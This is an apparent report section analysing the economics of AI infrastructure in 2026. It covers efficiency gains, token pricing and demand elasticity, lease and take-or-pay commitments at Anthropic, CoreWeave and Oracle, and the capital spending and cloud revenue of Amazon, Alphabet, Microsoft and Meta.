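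The estimated threefold yearly increase in tokens is for tokens of a given quality. It includes gains from newer models that need less computing to match an older one, so the same model doesn't produce three times as many tokens every year.

Developers get some of these savings by spending more on training. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the answers of a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that making a model ten times cheaper to run this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. That can be worthwhile for a model with many users, but it moves part of the cost from inference to research.

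Training has become more efficient too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability. It uses three Llama model families to estimate how much capability extra training compute adds, and attributes the remaining progress to better algorithms and data. Those improvements added about 0.30 points a year, and achieving the same gain using more compute alone would take about six times as much compute. The compute needed to train a model of a given capability therefore falls about sixfold a year, though the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

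Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress than Ho and colleagues did, but in small experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9 times a year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, and some improvements help more in larger runs, so these results don't rule out Ho and colleagues' figure.

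The most recent evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published some of the company's training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. The ceiling shows that better models haven't always needed enormous training runs, but it doesn't give a yearly rate of progress.

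### Price per token

Zhang and colleagues found very different price trends on OpenRouter, depending on what they held constant:

| Price measured | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| A given level of capability, speed and other features | –71% |
| The average token that customers bought | –17% |
| The same model versions over time, weighted by use | +11% |

New versions offer more capability per dollar, and customers move to them. The 11% increase came from two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their developers launched them at low prices, then raised the prices once customers had adopted the models.

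The formula needs a price and a token count of the same kind. Combining the 71% fall with a count of ordinary tokens would ignore the improvement in what each token is worth. Using tokens of a given quality throughout gives this result:

| Factor | Multiplied in a year by |
|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.16 |
| Tokens of a given quality per unit of compute | 3.2 |
| Price of a given quality | 0.29 |
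| **Revenue per dollar of capital** | **1.08** |

So revenue per dollar of capital barely changes, and higher memory prices could cancel the 8% gain. The estimate is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for efficiency alone gives results from 0.5 to 2.3. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year for the cheapest models at each level of performance. If prices overall fell that fast, revenue per dollar of capital would drop by 25–63%, but many customers buy other models.

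The calculation is also partly circular, because the efficiency estimate comes from the prices of open-weight models. A better test is to compare how fast prices fall for proprietary and open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues found that proprietary prices fell slightly faster. If the cost of running both kinds fell at a similar rate, developers of proprietary models were losing some of their margin in 2024 and 2025.

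Rental prices suggest that chips earned more in 2026. The rent for an H100 rose over the year, even though the price of an answer of a given quality kept falling. Customers probably would not keep paying more for an old chip unless they expected more value from each hour of use. Scarcity explains at least part of the increase, so the higher rents may not last.

### When cheaper tokens raise revenue

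The calculation above assumes that companies can sell all the extra tokens. Whether they can sell them depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. Cheaper tokens raise total revenue only if elasticity is above 1.

Suppose a company has $1 million of chips running at full capacity and sells 100 billion tokens a year at $10 per million. Then the price halves, and better software lets the same chips produce twice as many tokens. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as many tokens. If it is 1.5, they buy 2^1.5, or 2.83, times as many.

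| | Before | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Tokens sold | 100 billion | 141 billion | 283 billion |
| Revenue | $1 million | $0.71 million | $1.41 million |
| Capacity of the original chips | 100 billion | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| Chips the company needs to own | $1 million | $1 million, 29% idle | $1.41 million |
| Revenue per dollar of capital | $1.00 | $0.71 | $1.00 |

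With the lower elasticity, revenue falls and some of the chips sit idle. With the higher one, revenue rises by 41%, but the company has to buy 41% more chips, so strong demand makes the business larger but no less capital-intensive.

Each dollar of capital earns more only if the price falls by a smaller factor than efficiency rises. If the price in the high-elasticity case fell only to $6 per million tokens, the company would sell 215 billion tokens for $1.29 million. It would need $1.08 million of chips, so each dollar spent on chips would earn $1.20 in revenue.

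*A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (2026) models how falling prices affect phone companies that sell AI answers using spare capacity on the chips in their mobile networks. If prices fall at the same rate as efficiency rises, revenue grows until the spare capacity is all in use, then levels off at about $8,750 a week. If prices fall twice as fast, revenue shrinks from the first week and ends close to zero.

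Most estimates of the price elasticity of real demand are below 1, but they don't measure the elasticity of the whole market. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used 0.5–0.7% more. Because the more expensive models are often better, this comparison hides some of the effect of price. Zhang and colleagues adjust for capability and get an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version's share of the market. They warn that this may still be too low if expensive versions have advantages they couldn't measure.

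Total use suggests the opposite. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. If falling quality-adjusted prices had caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be nearly 3. But OpenRouter also gained customers, and coding agents created uses that hardly existed before, so the true elasticity must be lower. It remains uncertain whether it is above 1.

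Anthropic estimated that its price cuts directly cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to a filing quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The cuts came with new model versions and with discounts in customers' contracts. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion because customers used much more.

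Without the reductions, the same use would have brought in about $17.6 billion, so Anthropic gave up about 3.4% of its potential revenue. It needed only 3.5% more use to make up for that. The $600 million excludes any extra use that the lower prices may have encouraged. The same reduction repeated for four quarters would lower prices by about 13%, not far from the 17% fall in the average price on OpenRouter.

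### The case for falling returns

Cahn compares chip rental with airlines, arguing that competition in such businesses almost always pushes prices down to marginal cost unless a few companies control the market. On Yuan and Long's numbers, a million tokens cost 26 cents on a full cluster, but on one with spare capacity they add only 1.2 cents of electricity. A company with idle chips would therefore gain by accepting 5 cents. Its competitors would have to match that price or leave their own chips idle, and none of them would recover the cost of the hardware.

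*AI Models Are the New Rebar*, an essay that quotes Cahn, extends the argument to models. It reports that airlines' net profit averaged 0.8% of revenue between 1945 and 2000, and adds that switching to another AI model is easier than changing a flight.

In the essay's comparison, Alibaba charged $0.10 per million input tokens for Qwen 3.5 Flash, while Anthropic charged $3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alibaba reported that a related Qwen model matched or beat Sonnet on some benchmarks, but benchmarks a seller chooses are weak evidence that customers can substitute one model for another in their own work.

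However, customers can use different models for different requests. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes systems that send easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. It uses illustrative prices of $30 per million output tokens for a leading model and $1.20 for a small one. If Larkfield sent only a fifth of its output tokens to the leading model, it would pay an average of $6.96 per million, 77% less than if it used the leading model for everything. The leading model's developer would lose four fifths of its revenue from Larkfield's output tokens.

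Competition from open-weight models already affects where customers spend. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. This lets Cursor run more of its customers' requests without paying Anthropic or OpenAI for each token. Sacra also says OpenAI is cutting prices aggressively to attract developers.

Longer answers can use up the savings from cheaper tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and did more reasoning. On the science test, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per answer.

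How this affects revenue per dollar of capital depends on how customers pay. If they pay by the token, an agent that uses ten times as many tokens brings in ten times the revenue and needs ten times the computing, so the ratio stays about the same. If they pay a flat fee, the company pays for the extra computing itself. Sacra reports that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 varied with use, which gives it some protection. Products that rely on subscriptions or free users have less.

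### The case for rising returns

The argument that AI models are commodities is weakest for the most capable ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices in November 2025, but proprietary models made the fewest errors. Customers who need the highest accuracy therefore have fewer alternatives. In late 2026, according to Sacra, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5. The higher price shows that many buyers aren't just looking for the cheapest tokens, but it doesn't prove a higher margin, since the more capable model may also cost more to run.

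Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that capability matters much more than price for market share. Halving a version's price raises its share by about 60%, while adding one standard deviation of capability raises it 15-fold. To match that through price alone, the developer would have to cut the price to about a fiftieth of its original level, or about a thirteenth even at the most price-sensitive end of their range.

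Developers also keep the benefit of lower running costs until they change their prices. Suppose a version sells for $10 per million tokens and initially costs $4 to run, and its developer halves that cost over a year. After 12 weeks the cost is $3.41, and the gross margin has risen from 60% to 66%. By the end of the year the margin is 80%, but by then a typical frontier version has lost 96% of its market share. The developer keeps the gain for longer only if it can charge a similar price for the next version. Anthropic's $600 million estimate shows that some of the savings go to customers when new versions appear.

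Cloud computing is a better precedent for the optimists than airlines. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that Amazon's cloud business cut its prices 134 times after 2006, yet its operating margin reached a record 39.5% in early 2025, so its costs must have fallen faster than its prices. The essay attributes that success to switching costs that built up over years, and says AI developers are unlikely to build the same advantage from models alone. They might do so with products that store a customer's files, settings and working methods, as older software did.

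Meta has made one of the most ambitious forecasts. In October 2026, in remarks quoted by Fitzgerald, the company said its Muse models needed a great deal of computing power to run, but it expected their cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year. It expected Muse to become profitable once revenue was large enough, and highly profitable if efficiency kept improving quickly for several more years.

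A tenfold improvement is well above the average trend. Multiplying the 3.2-fold gain from algorithms by 1.16 for better chips gives 3.7-fold, and even the top of the confidence interval gives less than eightfold. A new system that Meta has had little time to optimize could still improve faster. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest level of performance on the science test fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. These are prices rather than costs, so lower profit margins may account for some of the fall.

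The savings would also depend on how people use Muse. Suppose a service costs $10 billion a year to run and brings in $2 billion. A tenfold improvement would lower that cost to $1 billion and make the service profitable. If customers also began using it for agents that needed five times as much computing, the cost would be $5 billion, and revenue would have to grow to two and a half times its current level to cover it.

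## Who owns the data centers and who only rents them

The company that sells an AI service often doesn't own the chips it runs on, so two companies that depend on the same data center can have very different capital intensity.

### The chain from chip maker to customer

Suppose a cloud company builds a data center for $100 million, half of which goes to a chip maker such as Nvidia. It rents the data center to an AI developer for $35 million a year. The developer uses it to sell $60 million of tokens a year to companies that build AI products, including Larkfield. Those companies collect $100 million a year from their own customers.

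| | Yearly revenue | Assets owned | Capital per dollar of revenue (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $35 million | $100 million | 2.9 |
| AI developer | $60 million | Almost none | About 0 |
| Companies selling AI products | $100 million | Almost none | About 0 |
| **Whole chain** | **$100 million** | **$100 million** | **1.0** |

The whole chain's revenue is $100 million. Adding up each company's revenue gives $195 million, but this counts the same money more than once, because the final customers' money pays for the tokens and the token money pays the rent. If the developer had bought the data center instead of renting it, its capital intensity, k, would be 1.7, and it would look like a heavy industry company even with the same chips and customers.

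Nvidia, the chip maker, has little of its own capital in this data center. It books a $50 million sale, and it doesn't own most of the factories because it designs its chips and pays other companies to make them.

Companies often operate at several points in the supply chain. Alphabet designs accelerators, owns data centers, trains models and sells products built on them, and it has begun selling its accelerators to others. Meta mostly uses its computing capacity itself rather than renting it out.

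Oracle rents out computing from data centers that it leases. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* reports that Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told investors in September 2025 that the company owned the equipment in its data centers but not the land or buildings.

### Leases, take-or-pay contracts and joint ventures

A lease gives a company the right to use a particular asset for a set period. Under American accounting rules, most long leases go on the tenant's balance sheet once the tenant can start using the asset, so a lease on an unfinished data center appears only in the notes to the accounts. A contract for computing capacity that doesn't give the customer control of particular machines usually isn't a lease, and the customer records the bills as an expense when they arrive.

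Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose Larkfield signs a five-year take-or-pay contract for press time at $130,000 a year instead of buying its $500,000 press. Its capital intensity is zero, but it has promised to pay $650,000 over the five years.

In a normal year, Larkfield has $170,000 of cash left after paying for press time, materials and its office. If sales fall from 50,000 books to 30,000, it loses $110,000. If it had bought the press with its own money, it would still have $20,000 left in the bad year, because it would have no rent to pay. By renting, Larkfield avoided having to raise $500,000 at the start, but it took on a fixed bill much like the payments on a loan.

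In a joint venture, a company shares ownership of a project with outside investors. Through joint ventures, Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost a total of $41 billion, Fitzgerald reports. It has committed to invest $8.2 billion, leaving its partners and their lenders to provide the other $32.8 billion. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029.

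If Meta had built both sites alone, the full $41 billion would have counted as its capital expenditure. Fitzgerald isn't sure that even Meta's 20% share will count. Who bears the risk depends on how long Meta has to keep renting. A lease for most of the buildings' lives would be close to a debt for Meta, while a short one would leave the investors to find another tenant.

### What Anthropic owes and what its customers owe

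Anthropic rents most of its computing and has committed to renting much more. Its October prospectus listed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI account for at least $389.9 billion of that. Contracts to lease chips raised the total to as much as $750 billion, and Anthropic will owe much of the money even if its customers don't need the computing. Nolan reports that a November 2 filing put Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

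That burden depends on when the payments fall due. Spread evenly, $895 billion would be about $90 billion a year over ten years, or $179 billion a year over five. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to grow considerably to cover even the ten-year schedule. Payments under contracts like these often start small and increase as new data centers open, which would give Anthropic more time to grow.

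At the end of June, Anthropic's contracts with customers included about $10.8 billion of revenue still to come. Its commitments to suppliers were about 70 times as large, using the $750 billion total. Many of the customer contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments.

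Many ordinary businesses have a similar mismatch, such as a restaurant that signs a ten-year lease although none of its diners has promised to come back. But the $895 billion Anthropic has signed for is 13 times its current yearly revenue, a larger multiple than a restaurant usually takes on.

Anthropic has been trying to reduce the gap by offering large customers cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These contracts pass part of the take-or-pay obligation to companies whose own customers may be able to leave at any time.

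Spare computing is also easy to sell while chips are scarce. Oracle told investors in September that it had rented out again, at a 20% higher price, all the accelerators whose contracts ended over the summer, and that most of those chips were at least four years old (龙, in *甲骨文电话会*). In such a market, Anthropic could probably find a taker for any capacity it had to give up, if its contracts allowed a transfer. But Anthropic would most likely have too much computing when demand was weak everywhere, and its competitors would then have too much as well.

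Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, as having $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The $924 billion equals about four and a half years of capital expenditure at the third quarter's pace. But not all of it will become capital expenditure, because Alphabet's long-term agreements also cover energy, which is an operating cost, and inventory, which includes systems it will sell.

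### CoreWeave and Oracle

CoreWeave and Oracle are the most capital-intensive of the large companies that sell AI computing. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) gives CoreWeave's latest forecasts and debt. 龙 reports Oracle's forecasts, and 凤凰网科技's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026) gives its debt. Oracle's fiscal 2027 ends in May 2027.

| | CoreWeave, 2026 | Oracle, fiscal 2027 |
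|---|---|---|
| Forecast capital expenditure | $37–39 billion | $90–95 billion |
| Forecast revenue | $13–13.3 billion | At least $90 billion |
| Capital intensity | About 290% | About 100% |
| Latest debt | $46.9 billion | $125 billion |
| Debt compared with forecast revenue | 3.6 times | 1.4 times |
| Contracted revenue still to come | $132.5 billion | $664 billion |

CoreWeave's capital intensity alone doesn't prove that it is "a structurally challenged business," as one analyst quoted by Dina called it. The company expects about 2.6 times as much revenue in 2026 as it forecast for 2025, which makes g about 0.95. With the round values used earlier (k = 1, d = 0.20 and a lag of one year), the growth formula gives a capital intensity of 296%, almost exactly what CoreWeave expects. If growth stopped, it would give 20%.

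Other values fit equally well. A k of 1.5 and a lag of six and a half months also give about 290%, but the ratio would then settle at 30% without growth. Either way, most of CoreWeave's spending pays for expansion.

The debt is more worrying than the capital intensity, because it will remain after growth slows. CoreWeave's interest costs were $846 million in the third quarter, or 23% of its $3.66 billion revenue. Its operating income was $207 million, so it lost $709 million after interest and other items. Some of the borrowed money presumably paid for data centers that aren't open yet, which should add to income later.

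CoreWeave can borrow more cheaply when it uses its customers' contracts as security. Early talks on its next loan of this kind pointed to an interest rate of 7–7.5%, about half what its riskier bonds pay. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that at current rates the parent company didn't intend to sell more unsecured debt through 2027. Lenders evidently trust the customers' promises more than they trust CoreWeave. A developer's take-or-pay contract therefore helps the data center's owner pay for the chips, as well as reserving computing for the developer.

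Oracle's ratio is lower partly because it still has a large software business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), citing a company filing, reports capital expenditure of $28.5 billion and revenue of $19.34 billion for the quarter to August, a capital intensity of 147%. Cloud infrastructure, the business that rents out computing, brought in $7.39 billion of that revenue. If all the capital expenditure went to cloud infrastructure, that business's capital spending was nearly four times its revenue.

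Oracle's spending has also risen quickly. It spent $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025 and in September 2025 expected to spend about $35 billion in fiscal 2026. By March 2026 it had raised that forecast to $50 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its forecast for fiscal 2027 is more than four times what it spent in fiscal 2025.

If Oracle still rents the land and buildings for its data centers, even these figures leave out part of what the data centers cost. Buildings and their equipment recently made up 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure. If the same share were missing from Oracle's capital expenditure, including it would raise Oracle's capital intensity this year from about 100% to nearly 160%. That estimate is probably too high, because Alphabet's 35% may include the kinds of power and cooling equipment that Oracle buys itself.

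Oracle's customers pay for some of the hardware. Oracle reported that customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion worth of accelerators under its large AI contracts. It expects total capital spending of $90–95 billion this fiscal year, but net cash capital spending of no more than $70 billion. Advance payments from customers probably account for much of the difference.

Those payments also make free cash flow look better. In the quarter to August, Oracle's operating cash flow was $23 billion, more than its revenue, which is hardly possible unless customers are paying far in advance. Free cash flow was still about minus $5 billion, and would have been much lower if customers had paid only as they used the computing.

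Oracle expects about half of its $664 billion of contracted revenue to arrive within three years, an average of $111 billion a year. The rest is due later, so its investment depends on whether its customers can still pay around 2030. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from selling shares in fiscal 2026, and expects to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027.

### Companies that only use AI

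Most companies that adopt AI never buy an accelerator. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) followed 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. It used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade the passages about AI in each company's annual reports on a scale from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI deeply built into the business). In 2025, 21% of companies scored 4 or 5.

They then compared each company with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. Companies that reached the top score had capital intensity 0.5 percentage points lower than they would have had with the bottom score. The margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, so the result is consistent with no effect or a small increase, but not with a large increase for the typical company. Average capital intensity in the sample was 8%.

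Yu and colleagues attribute this to how companies buy AI. Businesses pay for tokens, cloud computing and engineers' salaries, all of which are usually operating expenses. Fewer than six technology companies did the very heavy capital spending, over two years.

The study is good evidence that a business can use AI without becoming capital-intensive. It doesn't show that AI needs little capital, because it gives a retailer the same weight as Amazon. When the retailer buys tokens, the chips that produce them appear in the accounts of Amazon or another cloud company. We would expect the same finding if a few owners held nearly all the capital and rented it to everyone else.

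Apple is a partial exception among the largest technology companies. Yu and colleagues found that it had no jump in capital intensity comparable to those at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta after 2023, but it also scored lower than those companies for AI adoption. Apple's example shows that a technology giant could avoid building on that scale, at least through 2025, but not that a company can develop leading models without large amounts of computing, whether bought or rented.

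### Adding up the chain

The right way to combine capital expenditure and commitments depends on the question. A single company's exposure can be measured as its capital expenditure plus the rent it can't avoid that year, divided by its revenue. The developer in the invented chain has no capital expenditure, but if its contract is take-or-pay, its unavoidable rent equals 58% of its revenue. That percentage is a much better guide than capital expenditure alone to what would happen if its customers left.

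A total for the whole industry must leave out the developer's rent, because it pays for a data center that the cloud company has already counted. Suppose the developer has promised $175 million in rent over five years. Adding that to the cloud company's $100 million of capital expenditure and the chip maker's $50 million sale gives $325 million for a data center that cost $100 million. Adding OpenAI's commitment to Amazon, Amazon's spending on servers and the chip maker's revenue also counts the same spending more than once.

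Adding companies' capital expenditure together can count the same chips twice. Microsoft's figure includes some long leases, and the supplier may also report the leased chips as its own capital expenditure.

When a customer prepays Oracle and Oracle buys the chips, the chips are already counted in Oracle's capital expenditure, and the prepayment only funds the purchase. When the customer buys the chips and has Oracle run them, they count toward the customer's capital expenditure instead. Oracle then earns revenue from equipment it didn't buy, which lowers its capital intensity without reducing the capital that AI requires.

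Adding up the capital expenditure of the large cloud companies and Oracle leaves out the buildings that Oracle rents and most of the money going into Meta's joint ventures. The best correction is to add what the owners spend on construction. If that figure isn't public, the tenant's rent is a rough substitute, but adding both would count the same building twice.

Future commitments should also stay separate from this year's spending. Part of Alphabet's $924 billion in commitments will become capital expenditure when suppliers deliver the equipment, so anyone who includes it now will count it again in later years.

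## Spending and revenue at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon is mainly a retailer, Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft started out selling software. All four now put most of their capital spending into data centers. The figures in the table come from their annual reports and earnings releases and are in billions of dollars. Microsoft's years end in June, and the last row for each company covers July to September 2026.

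| Company and period | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Capital intensity | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2015 | 107.0 | 4.6 | 4% | 7.3 |
| Amazon, 2019 | 280.5 | 12.7 | 5% | 25.8 |
| Amazon, 2022 | 514.0 | 58.3 | 11% | –11.6 |
| Amazon, 2025 | 716.9 | 128.3 | 18% | 11.2 |
| Amazon, latest quarter | 201.9 | 75.9 | 38% | Negative |
| Alphabet, 2015 | 75.0 | 9.9 | 13% | 16.1 |
| Alphabet, 2019 | 161.9 | 23.5 | 15% | 31.0 |
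| Alphabet, 2022 | 282.8 | 31.5 | 11% | 60.0 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 402.8 | 91.4 | 23% | 73.3 |
| Alphabet, latest quarter | 127.6 | 51.4 | 40% | –9.1 |
| Microsoft, 2015 | 93.6 | 5.9 | 6% | 23.1 |
| Microsoft, 2019 | 125.8 | 13.9 | 11% | 38.3 |
| Microsoft, 2022 | 198.3 | 23.9 | 12% | 65.1 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 281.7 | 64.6 | 23% | 71.6 |
| Microsoft, latest quarter | 92.3 | 39.4 | 43% | Positive |
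| Meta, 2015 | 17.9 | 2.5 | 14% | 6.1 |
| Meta, 2019 | 70.7 | 15.7 | 22% | 20.7 |
| Meta, 2022 | 116.6 | 32.0 | 27% | 18.4 |
| Meta, 2025 | 201.0 | 72.2 | 36% | 43.6 |
| Meta, latest quarter | 64.6 | 34.9 | 54% | –2.1 |

The capital expenditure figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft exclude finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Meta's figures include the principal it repays on such leases, except in 2015. With finance leases included, Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the latest quarter, or 39% of revenue, and Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, or 49%.

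### Data centers before the AI boom

Alphabet's capital intensity was 13% in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT appeared. That was more than three times Microsoft's level in fiscal 2000. A search engine needs many computers to store a copy of much of the web and answer billions of queries from it. In a filing from that period, available on CapEdge, Alphabet told shareholders it would "invest heavily in our systems, data centers, real estate and facilities."

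Amazon looked less capital-intensive in 2015 than it was, because it leased much of its equipment. Amazon (2016) reported free cash flow of $7.3 billion for the year, but only $2.5 billion after subtracting lease repayments and equipment acquired under leases. Adding the difference to capital expenditure would raise Amazon's capital intensity from 4% to about 9%.

The four companies spent 8% of their combined revenue on capital expenditure in 2015, 10% in 2019 and 13% in 2022. From 2015 to 2022, their revenue grew 3.8-fold and their annual capital expenditure 6.4-fold. Capital spending was already growing faster than revenue before the AI boom, as Microsoft moved into cloud computing, Meta built its own data centers and Amazon added warehouses.

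Alphabet was the exception. Although it depends on data centers, its revenue rose by 75% between 2019 and 2022 while its capital expenditure rose by only 34%, so its free cash flow nearly doubled.

Amazon's negative free cash flow in 2022 is another precedent. The company had doubled its warehouse network during the pandemic and ended up with more space than it needed. It cut back, and free cash flow recovered to $36.8 billion in 2023. But a warehouse bought too early can still be useful several years later, while an accelerator may have lost much of its value by then.

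### The third quarter of 2026

The four companies' capital spending, including finance leases, was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined revenue grew by about 18%, and would have grown by about 20% if Amazon had not moved most of its Prime Day sale to the second quarter. Their combined capital intensity rose from 28% to 43% in a year.

Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, or 40% of its revenue of $127.6 billion. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the share was 23% a year earlier. Over that year, revenue rose by 25% and capital expenditure by 114%.

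The company-wide ratio understates how much capital the cloud business needs. If Search, YouTube and Alphabet's other businesses still spent 13% of their revenue on capital, as the whole company did in 2015, they would account for $12.6 billion of the quarter's capital spending. The remaining $38.8 billion would be for Google Cloud and AI research, and would equal about 126% of Google Cloud's revenue. Fitzgerald puts the capital expenditure of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, at $51.1 billion, or 111% of its revenue.

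Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter, and only Microsoft paid for its spending out of the cash it generated. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow over the past 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from timing. Changes in unpaid bills, taxes, inventory and similar items used $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion. That would still have been only half the free cash flow of a year earlier. Alphabet also paid $5.2 billion for a European fine that quarter, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

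Amazon (2026) reports that its operating cash flow for the past 12 months rose by 29% to $168.3 billion. Its free cash flow still fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, because yearly spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion.

Profits have held up much better than cash. Alphabet's operating income rose by 30% because most of what it spent on data centers has not yet been recorded as an expense. Depreciation in the quarter was $8.4 billion, less than a sixth of capital expenditure. At the depreciation rates given earlier for servers and buildings, a year of spending at the current pace would add $24–32 billion to annual depreciation, which is now running at about $33 billion.

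Depreciation is currently only 7% of Alphabet's revenue, and most of the spending is probably for growth. But the percentage is a poor guide to future replacement spending, because many of the new machines are not in service and so are not being depreciated yet.

Alphabet raised money from investors to cover the gap. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock. It had announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its capital spending is expected to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. If revenue keeps growing by 25% a year, spending in 2027 would be roughly 47% of revenue.

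### What the cloud businesses earned from the spending

The businesses that sell computing are growing very fast for their size. The next table compares their extra revenue with their parent companies' capital expenditure in calendar year 2025. The extra revenue is the increase in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, multiplied by four to give a yearly rate. The midpoints of the spending and revenue periods are about 13 months apart, slightly more than the lag of seven to 11 months estimated earlier. Microsoft's spending here includes finance leases.

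| | Google Cloud | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $30.7 billion | $46.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Growth over a year | 103% | 39% | 48% |
| Added revenue, yearly rate | $62 billion | $52 billion | $43 billion |
| Parent's capital expenditure in 2025 | $91 billion | $128 billion | $118 billion |
| Added revenue per dollar of that spending | $0.68 | $0.40 | $0.36 |

For the four companies combined, each dollar of capital expenditure in 2025 was followed by about 47 cents of added yearly revenue in 2026. The earlier payback example required $208 billion of yearly revenue on $765 billion of investment, or 27 cents per dollar. By this measure, the investment is bringing in enough revenue to pay for itself, although the example left out the engineers and sales staff that a cloud company also has to pay.

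The match between spending and revenue is loose, for several reasons:

- **Internal use.** Alphabet and Microsoft use many of their machines to train models and run their own products. That spending produces no cloud revenue, so the table understates what the machines rented to customers earn.
- **Advertising.** Some of Alphabet's data centers support Search, whose revenue rose by 12% to $63.4 billion. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that growth came from AI.
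- **Spending outside data centers.** Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes. If AWS received 65% of Amazon's spending in 2025, its share in the latest quarter, it added 62 cents per dollar instead of 40.
- **Hardware sales.** Google Cloud also sells complete systems built around its own accelerators, called TPUs. Those systems count as inventory while they wait for a buyer, not as capital expenditure, so the revenue from them makes Google Cloud's 68 cents look better.
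- **Better use of old machines.** Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that engineers had freed up computing capacity for customers and that token prices had been higher than expected (格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026)). Neither gain required new chips.

Higher memory prices added about $20 billion to Amazon's 2026 budget, but they affect next year's comparison more than this one. Other components have become more expensive too. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reports that the average price of Intel's server chips rose by 54% in a year, though Intel attributes most of the increase to customers choosing better chips.

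Amazon's forecasts imply that its next round of spending will add less revenue per dollar. If AWS grows by 40% over the coming year, its yearly revenue will rise by about $74 billion. That is 33 cents per dollar of the $220 billion Amazon plans to spend in 2026, down from 40 cents. Without the rise in memory prices, the figure would be 37 cents. The rest of the decline may only mean that Amazon is spending earlier, on sites that will open in 2028.

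### Order backlogs

An order backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. It is the best evidence that the new data centers already have buyers:

| | Backlog | Compared with current yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $568 billion | 4.6 times Google Cloud's |
| AWS | $578 billion | 3.1 times AWS's |
| Microsoft, all commercial products | $677 billion | 2.6 times Microsoft Cloud's |

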